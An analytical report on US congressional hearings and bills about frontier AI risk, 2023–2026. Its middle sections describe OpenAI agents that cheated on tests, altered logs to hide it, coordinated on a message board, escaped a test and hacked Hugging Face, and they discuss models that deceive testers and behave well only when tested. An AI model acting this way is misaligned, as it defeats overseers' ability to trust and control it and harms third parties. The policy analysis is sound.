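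### The former insiders

On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked on these problems inside technology companies:

- Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in November 2023, and left it after he returned.
- Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, on a team that looked for ways to control advanced AI, and resigned in February 2024.
- Margaret Mitchell had worked on AI ethics at Google. By 2024 she was at Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, though she testified for herself.
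- David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023.

Hawley said that these witnesses, unlike the executives who had testified before, didn't have a large financial interest in praising AI. That's true, but people who leave a company over safety aren't a random sample of its staff, and Toner had lost a public fight with Altman. Their most useful testimony was therefore about specific events that other people could check.

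In Hendrix's transcript, Toner described two incidents that journalists had already reported. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve launches, but Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without waiting for the board's approval. Later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. Some employees said the rush had kept the company from doing all the safety work it had promised.

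Hawley then read out Altman's earlier assurance that OpenAI tests extensively and brings in outside experts before it releases any new system, and asked Toner whether that was accurate. She said one could accurately describe the company that way, but that the real issue was "how much is enough" and who decides. An executive could truthfully tell Congress that a safety team had reviewed a product whether the team had helped design it from the beginning or first saw it two weeks before launch. Such answers may be harder to deal with than lies, because the law punishes false statements to Congress but not true ones that leave out how rushed the review was.

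Saunders had seen the same pressure as an OpenAI employee. He said the company often gave customers a release date and only then worked out how much safety testing would fit. He also said there were long periods when he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the access controls and stolen GPT-4. His old team no longer existed, and its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

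Mitchell and Harris talked more about careers. Companies promote people for launching things, and nobody can prove that their work prevented a scandal. Mitchell said people who focus on safety therefore tend to stay at the lower levels of a company, where they can do little to change it. At Google she got around this by giving her colleagues something to launch. She helped invent the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Model cards became common across the industry. Her success suggests that companies will adopt safety practices that fit their incentives, but it gives less reason to expect them to adopt practices that delay a launch.

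Harris thought competition punished companies that tried to be responsible. When Facebook showed people fewer viral videos in 2018, TikTok supplied them instead, and Facebook later brought in much the same videos to win its users back. Harris also repeated a story that he said people tell inside at least two of the biggest technology companies. In the story, the companies are running from a bear, which represents regulators, and the bear eats whoever is slowest. A company that believes this will spend just enough on safety to look better than its worst competitor.

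### Their timelines and requests

Toner said many people at the leading companies thought they might build AI as capable as a human in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it might take one to three. She didn't know who was right. Saunders thought three years was plausible and saw at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" in about that time. Mitchell doubted that "human-level intelligence" had a precise meaning, and preferred systems built for particular tasks because they are easier to test. Harris told Blumenthal that when such AI arrives might not matter much, because licensing, liability and labels on AI-generated content would help with both present and future harms.

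Saunders's three years don't end until September 2027. He warned that autonomous systems might carry out cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents did so less than two years later, although the damage was far from catastrophic.

Exit agreements were part of the reason the public hadn't heard much of this before. Saunders said OpenAI asked every departing employee to promise not to criticize the company or even reveal that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. Toner pointed out that whistleblower laws might not help, because they generally protect people who report that a company is breaking the law, and few laws covered AI development. Saunders wanted Congress to protect employees who report a serious risk to society, whether or not it is illegal, and to give them a government contact who understands the subject. Mitchell said that without such help,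 a worried employee faces a rich company's lawyers alone.

All four wanted companies to disclose more. Toner asked for transparency rules, outside audits, clearer liability, more research on testing and more technical experts in government. Saunders wanted independent testing before and after release, with the results shared. Mitchell wanted companies to document their data and models, and to think through foreseeable harms before development starts. Harris cared most about the wording of bills. In California he had watched lobbyists persuade legislators to replace "shall" with "may" at the last minute, which made the bills meaningless.

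Toner added that employees at several companies had told her they wanted outside guardrails "that we can point to". A safety team is more likely to delay a launch if it can cite a law and not just its own worries.

Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Toner liked the agreement in principle, but told Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, that its success would depend on what the testers got access to and when, both of which mattered a great deal two years later.

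### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's computers. Chris Painter, METR's president, explained the incident at Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing on September 30. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems do.

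OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Liu's account of the testimony. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide the cheating, including by interfering with logs. He called the break-in an offshoot of that larger effort. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction found around 17,600 actions by the attackers between July 9 and July 13.

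Only 7 percent of the agents took part, so a spot check could easily have missed them. An inspector who picked ten agents at random would have had about a 48 percent chance of picking none that were involved. Picking 100 would have cut that chance to less than 0.1 percent, but the inspector would have had to read days of activity by 100 agents. The check would also have worked only if the records were accurate, and the agents were trying to alter them.

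OpenAI apologized and called the attack a "new kind of security incident", FindLaw reported. The company said that the models had been running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible. Customers can take some reassurance from not having used that prototype, but the danger appeared inside the company, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

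The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California. The group sought a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers, and didn't ask for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Altman did not attend the hearing. A spokesperson told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, and that OpenAI had recently held dozens of meetings with members of both parties.

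### How much could outsiders check?

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack and let three outside researchers investigate it, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. Platformer noted that nobody had required the company to publish so much detail. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly count this in OpenAI's favor.

The researchers' access was limited, however. They had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week from July 7 to July 13. According to their statement in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. So the findings about that week are probably sound. But the investigation didn't settle what happened in earlier training incidents, or when agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.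 Kokotajlo complained about these gaps at the hearing, and a Senate inquiry has asked OpenAI about the restrictions on investigators, according to TechSpot.

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but two experts quoted by Common Dreams said no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. They wanted a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and examine the systems involved. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a paper for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) also called for the government to examine the systemic failures behind such attacks, as a step toward regulation.

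METR wanted companies to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models and look at the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

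Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many other incidents. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, also asked about incident reporting. Under a voluntary system, a company that looks hard for problems and publishes them can appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Requiring every company to report would at least reduce this disadvantage.

METR had also warned before the attack that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run on their own without people knowing. It reached this conclusion after studying the four companies' internal models that spring. Voluntary access had produced a good warning, but no law required the companies to act on it before their next test.

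### Hobbhahn's case for testing throughout development

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers didn't expect better security alone to solve the problem. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, argued for monitoring models much earlier. He said researchers were already seeing models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals.

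Like Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn warned that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. He therefore asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations", which would give qualified independent researchers the same access as employees throughout development (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). He also wanted better monitoring during training, testing and use.

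Suppose Tern, the imaginary model from earlier, starts deceiving its testers in the second month of training. By the fifth month it has learned to behave well whenever it recognizes a test. A tester who receives only the finished model sees nothing wrong, but a researcher who has been there since the first month knows about the earlier deception and can check whether it has stopped altogether or only during tests. The researcher could also inspect internal experiments like the one OpenAI's agents escaped from.

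Mitchell had suggested something similar in 2024, when she told Durbin that government staff could work inside a company under a confidentiality agreement. A law requiring this kind of work would probably benefit Hobbhahn's organization, but his reasoning doesn't depend on who does the work. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that governments and outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify companies' safety claims without deeper access.

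Even an embedded researcher needs to understand what the model is doing. Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. The year before, researchers had studied an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English or fully understandable. Another model could perhaps learn to translate it, but Hobbhahn called that "a very brittle solution". He wanted Congress to require developers to keep this reasoning readable. That would limit how they build models, and they might resist it if unreadable reasoning worked better.

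### Who pays, and what must the victim prove?

Hawley's simpler answer was "if you break it, you pay for it." He considered an AI agent a product like any other. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that he wanted developers to face product-liability standards. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley said developers would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

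Covering both groups makes sense. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, told the senators about an attacker who used an AI system against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed, but if it had succeeded, most people would have blamed the attacker first. At Hugging Face, by contrast, no user had asked the agents to break in.

Suppose that while its developer is testing it, Tern breaks into a hospital's computers and shuts down equipment, and a patient dies. Under a recklessness standard, the patient's family would generally have to show that the developer ignored a serious risk it knew about. The developer might reply that it took the same precautions as other developers. This defense has been weaker since July 2026, because every developer now knows agents can escape from a test, but the family would still need evidence from inside the company.

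Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed strict liability for such cases. The family would have to prove that Tern caused the death, but not that the developer was careless. Ohm wanted this rule for serious physical injury, death and damage to critical infrastructure. For other losses, he suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, so that people could sue developers and deployers when an agent carries out a cyberattack.

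In criminal cases, prosecutors generally must also prove intent, because legislators wrote hacking laws with human hackers in mind. Tern's developer didn't intend to attack the hospital, and a court can't send Tern to prison. Hawley's promised criminal penalties for AI companies may therefore achieve little unless the law also lets prosecutors prove something less than intent, such as recklessness.

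Ohm thought existing law was of some use. Victims might already be able to sue for negligence or under product-liability law, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. He praised the flexibility of court-made law but expected "a lot of confusing case law" if Congress left everything to the courts.

Kim and Blumenthal wanted mandatory standards as well. Kim said Congress couldn't rely on voluntary commitments that might be "just empty declarations", and Blumenthal promoted a bill he had written with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. The day before, Kim had spoken in the Senate for a bill from Mark Warner. It would create an AI Safety Board at the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).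 Developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Cruz blocked the bill, saying it gave the board and the department too much authority.

The 45-day review wouldn't have saved the patient if Tern was still months from release. The security controls might have, if they covered how a company isolates its agents during tests. Liability wouldn't have directly protected the patient, but it would compensate the family, which Warner's standards alone might not. Congress could adopt both liability and the standards. Hawley seemed to agree, writing in *The Washington Post* the same week that models should go through mandatory testing before deployment.

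### Can the threat of paying prevent a catastrophe?

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a company worth $500 billion can save $20 billion by skipping some safety work, which adds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm to society is $100 billion, five times what the company saves. But the company can't lose more than the $500 billion it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion. Even if the courts work perfectly, it expects to gain $15 billion by skipping the work.

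Strict liability doesn't solve this, because the company still can't pay for all the damage, and it would pay nothing if the catastrophe killed everyone who might sue. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters and give insurers a reason to inspect their customers, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

Near misses are also a problem for lawsuits. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses, but these may be small compared with the danger the attack revealed, and a developer might pay them and carry on. Courts could add punitive damages, but a regulator could order the company to fix its test environment before running any more agents.

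Supporters of liability can reply that a regulator has to guess what will go wrong. An official who wrote containment rules in 2025 might not have thought of hundreds of agents organizing themselves on a secret message board. A rule that makes developers pay for the damage their systems cause covers that case and whatever happens next. It also lets the developer, who knows the system best, choose the precautions.

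Toner gave a good example of this in 2024. When the rules made banks pay for credit card fraud, the banks invented better security, although nobody had told them how. But she also warned that liability hadn't worked especially well for software and cybersecurity. Banks also see many small frauds, so they can learn from their losses, while an AI developer might get only one chance to learn from a catastrophe. Liability therefore seems well suited to common harms that companies can pay for, while rules set in advance are better for rare harms that nobody could repair, even if officials get some of the details wrong.

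### Voluntary promises in 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, seven leading companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, including with outside experts, protect them from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Harris told senators 14 months later that he had seen "very little clear progress" on such promises.

Harris supported this with an example from a different pledge, in which several AI companies agreed to keep child sexual abuse material out of their models. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported finding such images in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Harris said one company took down its copy of the model only weeks before the hearing, around the time he contacted it for an article, and other copies stayed on Hugging Face. Mitchell, who worked there, said she hadn't known. She added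 that searching for this material can itself break the law, so companies may have had better reasons for some of the delay than Harris suggested.

Saunders pointed to a more general weakness in the voluntary frameworks companies were adopting, which add precautions once a model reaches a dangerous level. By then, a company may have spent billions of dollars on the model and have customers waiting for it, which makes the commitment harder to keep.

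On September 29, 2026, the day before the "Rogue AI" hearing, President Trump and technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", listed layers of controls and audits, and left open whether these steps would later become law. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people."

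Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, offered a more practical defense. He wanted the industry to work out which rules it could operate under, and then perhaps create a certification like those for international quality management standards. Brian Schatz replied, in effect, that the signatories' character wasn't the issue. He asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

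If every major company keeps the same promise, none loses customers by keeping it, which would solve the problem in Harris's story about the bear. But competitors can't freely agree to hold back products, because antitrust law may treat that as collusion. This is presumably one reason the AI companies were lobbying for an exemption. Hawley refused to consider it, and said he didn't want them writing the regulations either. A government standard would apply to all of them without a private agreement.

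Two weeks before the signing, 20 organizations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, had asked the Senate for such standards in a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also signed (ARI, 2026). The groups argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted the government to set the rules, and independent auditors to check every developer.

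On December 3, the White House announced dates for putting the Accord into practice. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These dates are useful because it is easier to tell whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has tested a model enough. If a company falsely claimed in public to have an auditor, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the claim as deceptive.

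But the deadline for hiring auditors comes a month before the one for minimum standards, so some auditors may have to start without standards. The commitments are still voluntary, and the government can't use them to make a company hold back a model after a bad audit. They also don't give employees who report problems the legal protection Saunders wanted. The internal safety teams that Saunders and Harris had worked on no longer existed by the time the two testified.

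## What the hearings led to

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law limiting how companies develop or release frontier AI, but members had introduced bills containing most of the limits that witnesses had proposed since 2023. Some of these bills grew out of a hearing, as their sponsors said. Others only resemble the testimony, and several of the 2026 bills seem to have been prompted more by accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic than by testimony.

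### From a licensing framework to a testing bill

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 has the clearest link to the hearings, since Blumenthal told witnesses that he could trace its proposals to specific comments from Altman and others. But he and Hawley never introduced the whole framework as a bill, so Congress never voted on the licensing body it proposed.

In June 2023, a month after Hawley asked at a hearing why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies, he and Blumenthal introduced a short bill to stop companies from using Section 230 as a defense in lawsuits over generative AI. That December, Hawley asked on the Senate floor to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block, and Cruz objected.

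Welch had told the May hearing that he would reintroduce his bill for a digital commission, and he did so two days later with Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat. That bill, which also didn't pass, would have created a regulator for online platforms, including some that use AI to produce content, but not a license for powerful models.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to frontier models in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before releasing such a model, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would look for dangers such as loss of control and recommend permanent rules to Congress.

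The bill takes its testing requirement from the framework, and before that from witnesses such as Amodei, but it drops the license. That was probably sensible if the senators wanted a bill that could pass. The Department of Energy's laboratories already do classified work on nuclear weapons, so Congress wouldn't have to build a new agency. However, the penalty seems to fall mainly on a company that refuses the tests, not on one whose model does badly. If Tern, the imaginary model from earlier, showed signs of trying to escape, Congress might still need another law to keep it off the market, and the framework had much the same gap.

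In September 2025, Hawley also put his preference for lawsuits into a bill, the AI LEAD Act, which he introduced with Durbin. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them under federal law, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Both senators had raised the idea at the May 2023 hearing, but the more immediate cause may have been a September 2025 Senate hearing about chatbots and children's mental health.

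### The closed forums and the 2024 roadmap

While the Judiciary subcommittee held public hearings, Schumer held similar sessions in private, called AI Insight Forums. The first took place on September 13, 2023, the day after Smith, Dally and Hartzog testified, and eight more followed by early December. Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta attended the first. Schumer said afterward that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI.

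That show of hands wasn't very informative, because Marcus, who wanted a safety review before release, and Montgomery, who wanted no new agency, could both have raised theirs. Hawley stayed away from the first forum and objected to taking advice from powerful companies behind closed doors.

In May 2024 Schumer published a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Rounds and Todd Young of Indiana. It recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense. It also recommended that committees work out when the law should require testing before a model's release. It didn't propose a licensing agency or a pause. Rounds had argued against a pause in April 2023.

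The roadmap came out of the forums and is linked to the hearings mostly because some of the same people spoke at both. Russell was one of them, but the roadmap left out his proposed rule that developers must prove safety first. The senators left the committees to write the bills. The Commerce Committee approved several on standards and testing that summer, but they expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then Cruz was taking over the committee.

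Congress might have failed to pass a law even without the delay caused by the forums. Democrats controlled the Senate and both parties were worried, but Republicans held the House, and the senators who wanted action didn't agree on what it should be.

### Two House bills in the week of the OpenAI disclosure

On July 23, 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to take these steps if its system could cause catastrophic harm.

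Russell had asked the Senate for a kill switch three years before the House shutdown bill was introduced, and in June 2025 Moran had asked witnesses where to draw a red line for AI that does its own research. But Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented the bill as following OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which had become public that week. The sponsors probably started drafting it earlier, since few bills go from an idea to an introduction in days, so the breach may have influenced the timing of the bill more than the decision to write it.

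On the same day, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, including independent audits, incident reports and model cards. These duties mostly match the testing proposal. At a 2024 Senate hearing, Toner had asked for outside audits and Mitchell had said she helped invent the model card. Model cards were already common by then, so the overlap is only weak evidence that Mitchell's testimony influenced the bill.

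The July version also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Congresswoman Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

Among the sponsors, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to the system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week, in a release from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and advocates who had commented on an earlier draft, according to the Office of Congressman Obernolte. Neither explanation mentions a hearing. The hearings may still have had an effect, since a press release is more likely to mention that week's news than testimony from two years earlier.

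The earlier draft had already split the Democrats. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described some as pursuing compromise with Republicans and others as wanting sweeping regulation. The main dispute was over preemption, as the July bill would have replaced state rules with national ones. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats considered this unacceptable. Party leaders were also annoyed that Trahan had proposed the bill without going through them.

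### Letters and investigations

On August 10, Greg Casar's office released three letters from House Democrats. In one, the signatories asked Speaker Johnson for public hearings and said that Congress had "completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI. They wanted executives to testify about what caused the recent incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. In June, after meeting Altman, Johnson had described a "light touch" framework, and Stanciuc saw no sign that Johnson had changed his mind.

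The other two letters, to OpenAI and Anthropic, contained 23 questions, with answers due by August 24. Twenty-nine members signed the OpenAI letter, which Casar led with Doris Matsui, a California Democrat. One question was whether a model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. Investigators could look for the answer in company records.

Hawley opened his own investigation in early September. In a letter to Altman, he asked 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's response, and requested a wide range of internal documents by October 1 (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). He called it "reckless" that OpenAI hadn't taken more drastic action after its researchers learned the agents had gone rogue. He also complained that the company had redacted important details from its report and given outside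 investigators too little information.

Hawley's letter followed a technical report that OpenAI published in late August and a series of public warnings from AI researchers. Jacob Coxon had just quit Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Hawley used these warnings to broaden his inquiry from one breach to the existential risk of new AI products.

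In this case the investigation began before the hearing, which was held on September 30. Altman had until October 1 to respond, so unless OpenAI replied early, the senators had to question the other witnesses without its answers.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers to either set of questions. Its main public response was the technical report, which came out within days of the House deadline, though it isn't clear that the letter affected the timing. When Hawley's letter became public, a spokesperson told Kapko that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published "a detailed report on what happened". The report contained a lot of information, but OpenAI chose what to include. The internal messages Hawley requested would have let senators check the company's account against what its staff wrote at the time.

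In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX. The lawmakers asked each company about its security practices and any cases of AI acting in ways its designers didn't intend, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026).

### Senate talks that stalled

In September 2026 senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader bill. They discussed letting the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Lawyers call the obligation to take such steps a duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would have let the government block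 unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

This was closer to Russell's burden of proof than most of the bills that followed, though "reasonable steps" is a much easier standard to meet than a guarantee of safety, because a company could take every reasonable step and still be unable to show that its model was safe.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29, the day before the "Rogue AI" hearing. The hearing therefore came too late to help much before the midterms. Hashim and Irwin described a reported bill from John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, as a long way from a deal. They quoted Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of technology regulation, who thought there could be no compromise unless Democrats accepted preemption of state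 rules for frontier models.

### The December bills

Democrats won the midterms, and by early December there were three stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues found that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations for advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require approval before a model's release, a form of the licensing proposal. Hashim and colleagues thought the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. If so, the main difference is that companies could no longer decline to cooperate.

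Schiff had explained his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). He cited four years of conversations with experts and companies, and recent cases of researchers losing control of agents. He also compared AI to social media, which he said Congress had failed to regulate. Senators had said almost the same thing at the first Judiciary hearing in May 2023, when Schiff was still in the House.

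Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still emphasizes testing. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. By dropping preemption, Trahan may have gained Democratic votes but lost the bill's most important Republican, Obernolte, who had not joined the new version.

Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, followed by a discussion draft, which is text that members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The act combines testing with pacing and includes emergency powers to halt a model. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, which is close to what Hawley and Ohm wanted at the September hearing.

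The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline's plan to embed government evaluators in the companies closely resembles what Mitchell suggested in 2024 and Hobbhahn requested in September 2026. The idea was already circulating before Hobbhahn testified. Two weeks earlier, Schiff had called monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer credited "recent AI incidents" and expert warnings, but did not name a hearing or a witness.

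The pacing proposal also predated the September hearing at which Kokotajlo argued for it. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A smaller House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, "responds directly" to that statement, according to the Office of Congressman Whitesides. It would have the government track how well AI systems can develop their successors, which anyone enforcing a limit would need to know first.

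The SAFE draft's biggest weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in July 2027, they would start in January 2029. Kokotajlo had told senators there was about an even chance that companies would reach superintelligence before then. On his forecast, the emergency power might be the only part of the law in force when that happens. Erdil forecast full automation in about 2040, and on that timeline 18 months would be a reasonable period for writing careful standards.

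### Who pressed for limits, and who resisted

Some members' positions changed considerably between 2023 and 2026. The table includes members who pressed for binding limits and others who resisted them.

| Member | Position at a hearing | What they later sponsored or did | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) | 2023: an agency with real power to enforce rules | 2023 framework; 2025 evaluation bill | From a new licensing body to tests at the Department of Energy |
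| Josh Hawley (R-MO) | 2023: a right to sue; distrusted agencies | 2023 framework; 2025 evaluation bill; AI LEAD Act; 2026 liability bill for AI agents | Accepted mandatory federal testing as well as lawsuits |
| Lindsey Graham (R-SC) | 2023: a federal agency to license AI | July 2023 bill with Elizabeth Warren to license the largest online platforms | His bill covered platforms more than AI models |
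| Richard Durbin (D-IL) | 2023: regretted shielding online platforms from lawsuits | AI LEAD Act | Little |
| Peter Welch (D-VT) | 2023: a digital commission | Bill for that commission, two days later | None |
| Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) | 2025: asked where to draw a red line for AI that does its own research | AI Kill Switch Act | From a question to a specific shutdown power |
| Maria Cantwell (D-WA) | 2025: shared technical standards | October 2026 framework for "constant oversight" of frontier models | Wanted much stronger supervision |
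| Andy Kim (D-NJ) | 2026: mandatory standards | Spoke for Mark Warner's AI Safety Board bill | None |
| Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Greg Casar (D-TX) | Worked mainly through panels, briefings and letters | Bill to ban superintelligence | Sanders first sought a halt to new data centers |
| Ted Cruz (R-TX) | 2025: opposed prior approval; favored a ten-year halt to state rules | Blocked Warner's bill in 2026 | None on frontier models |
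| Brett Guthrie (R-KY) | 2025: chaired the House committee that proposed the halt to state rules | Partly endorsed the July FRONTIER Act; supported a kill switch | Accepted an emergency limit |
| Mike Johnson (R-LA) | Did not schedule the hearing Casar requested | Favored a light touch | None |

Guthrie's change may be the most significant, because he chaired the House committee with the most control over AI legislation. In October 2026 he said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A kill switch would restrict developers much less than a license, since the government would act only in an emergency, but many Republicans who reject prior approval could probably accept it.

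In 2023 Hawley expected any agency to end up serving the industry, but two years later he sponsored a bill that would give a federal department the power to test every frontier model. He still supported lawsuits, but seems to have decided that he wanted federal testing as well.

### What became law

As of June 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored the act, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them quickly. The law regulates a harmful use of AI, as Montgomery had recommended, and doesn't affect whether a company may train or release a model.

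Congress also passed AI provisions in the defense act for 2026. They cover how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, so they don't restrict commercial developers in general. None of the frontier bills described above had passed by December 4, 2026, and the White House Accord was voluntary.

Arguably the most important vote left state laws alone. After Cruz promoted a ten-year "learning period" at the May 2025 hearing, Republicans tried to put a version of it into their budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* records that the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Cruz was among those who voted to remove it.

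That vote left states free to act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties are binding, but they are mostly transparency rules, and neither law requires a company to get a license or slow down.

### The safety caucus and the plans for 2027

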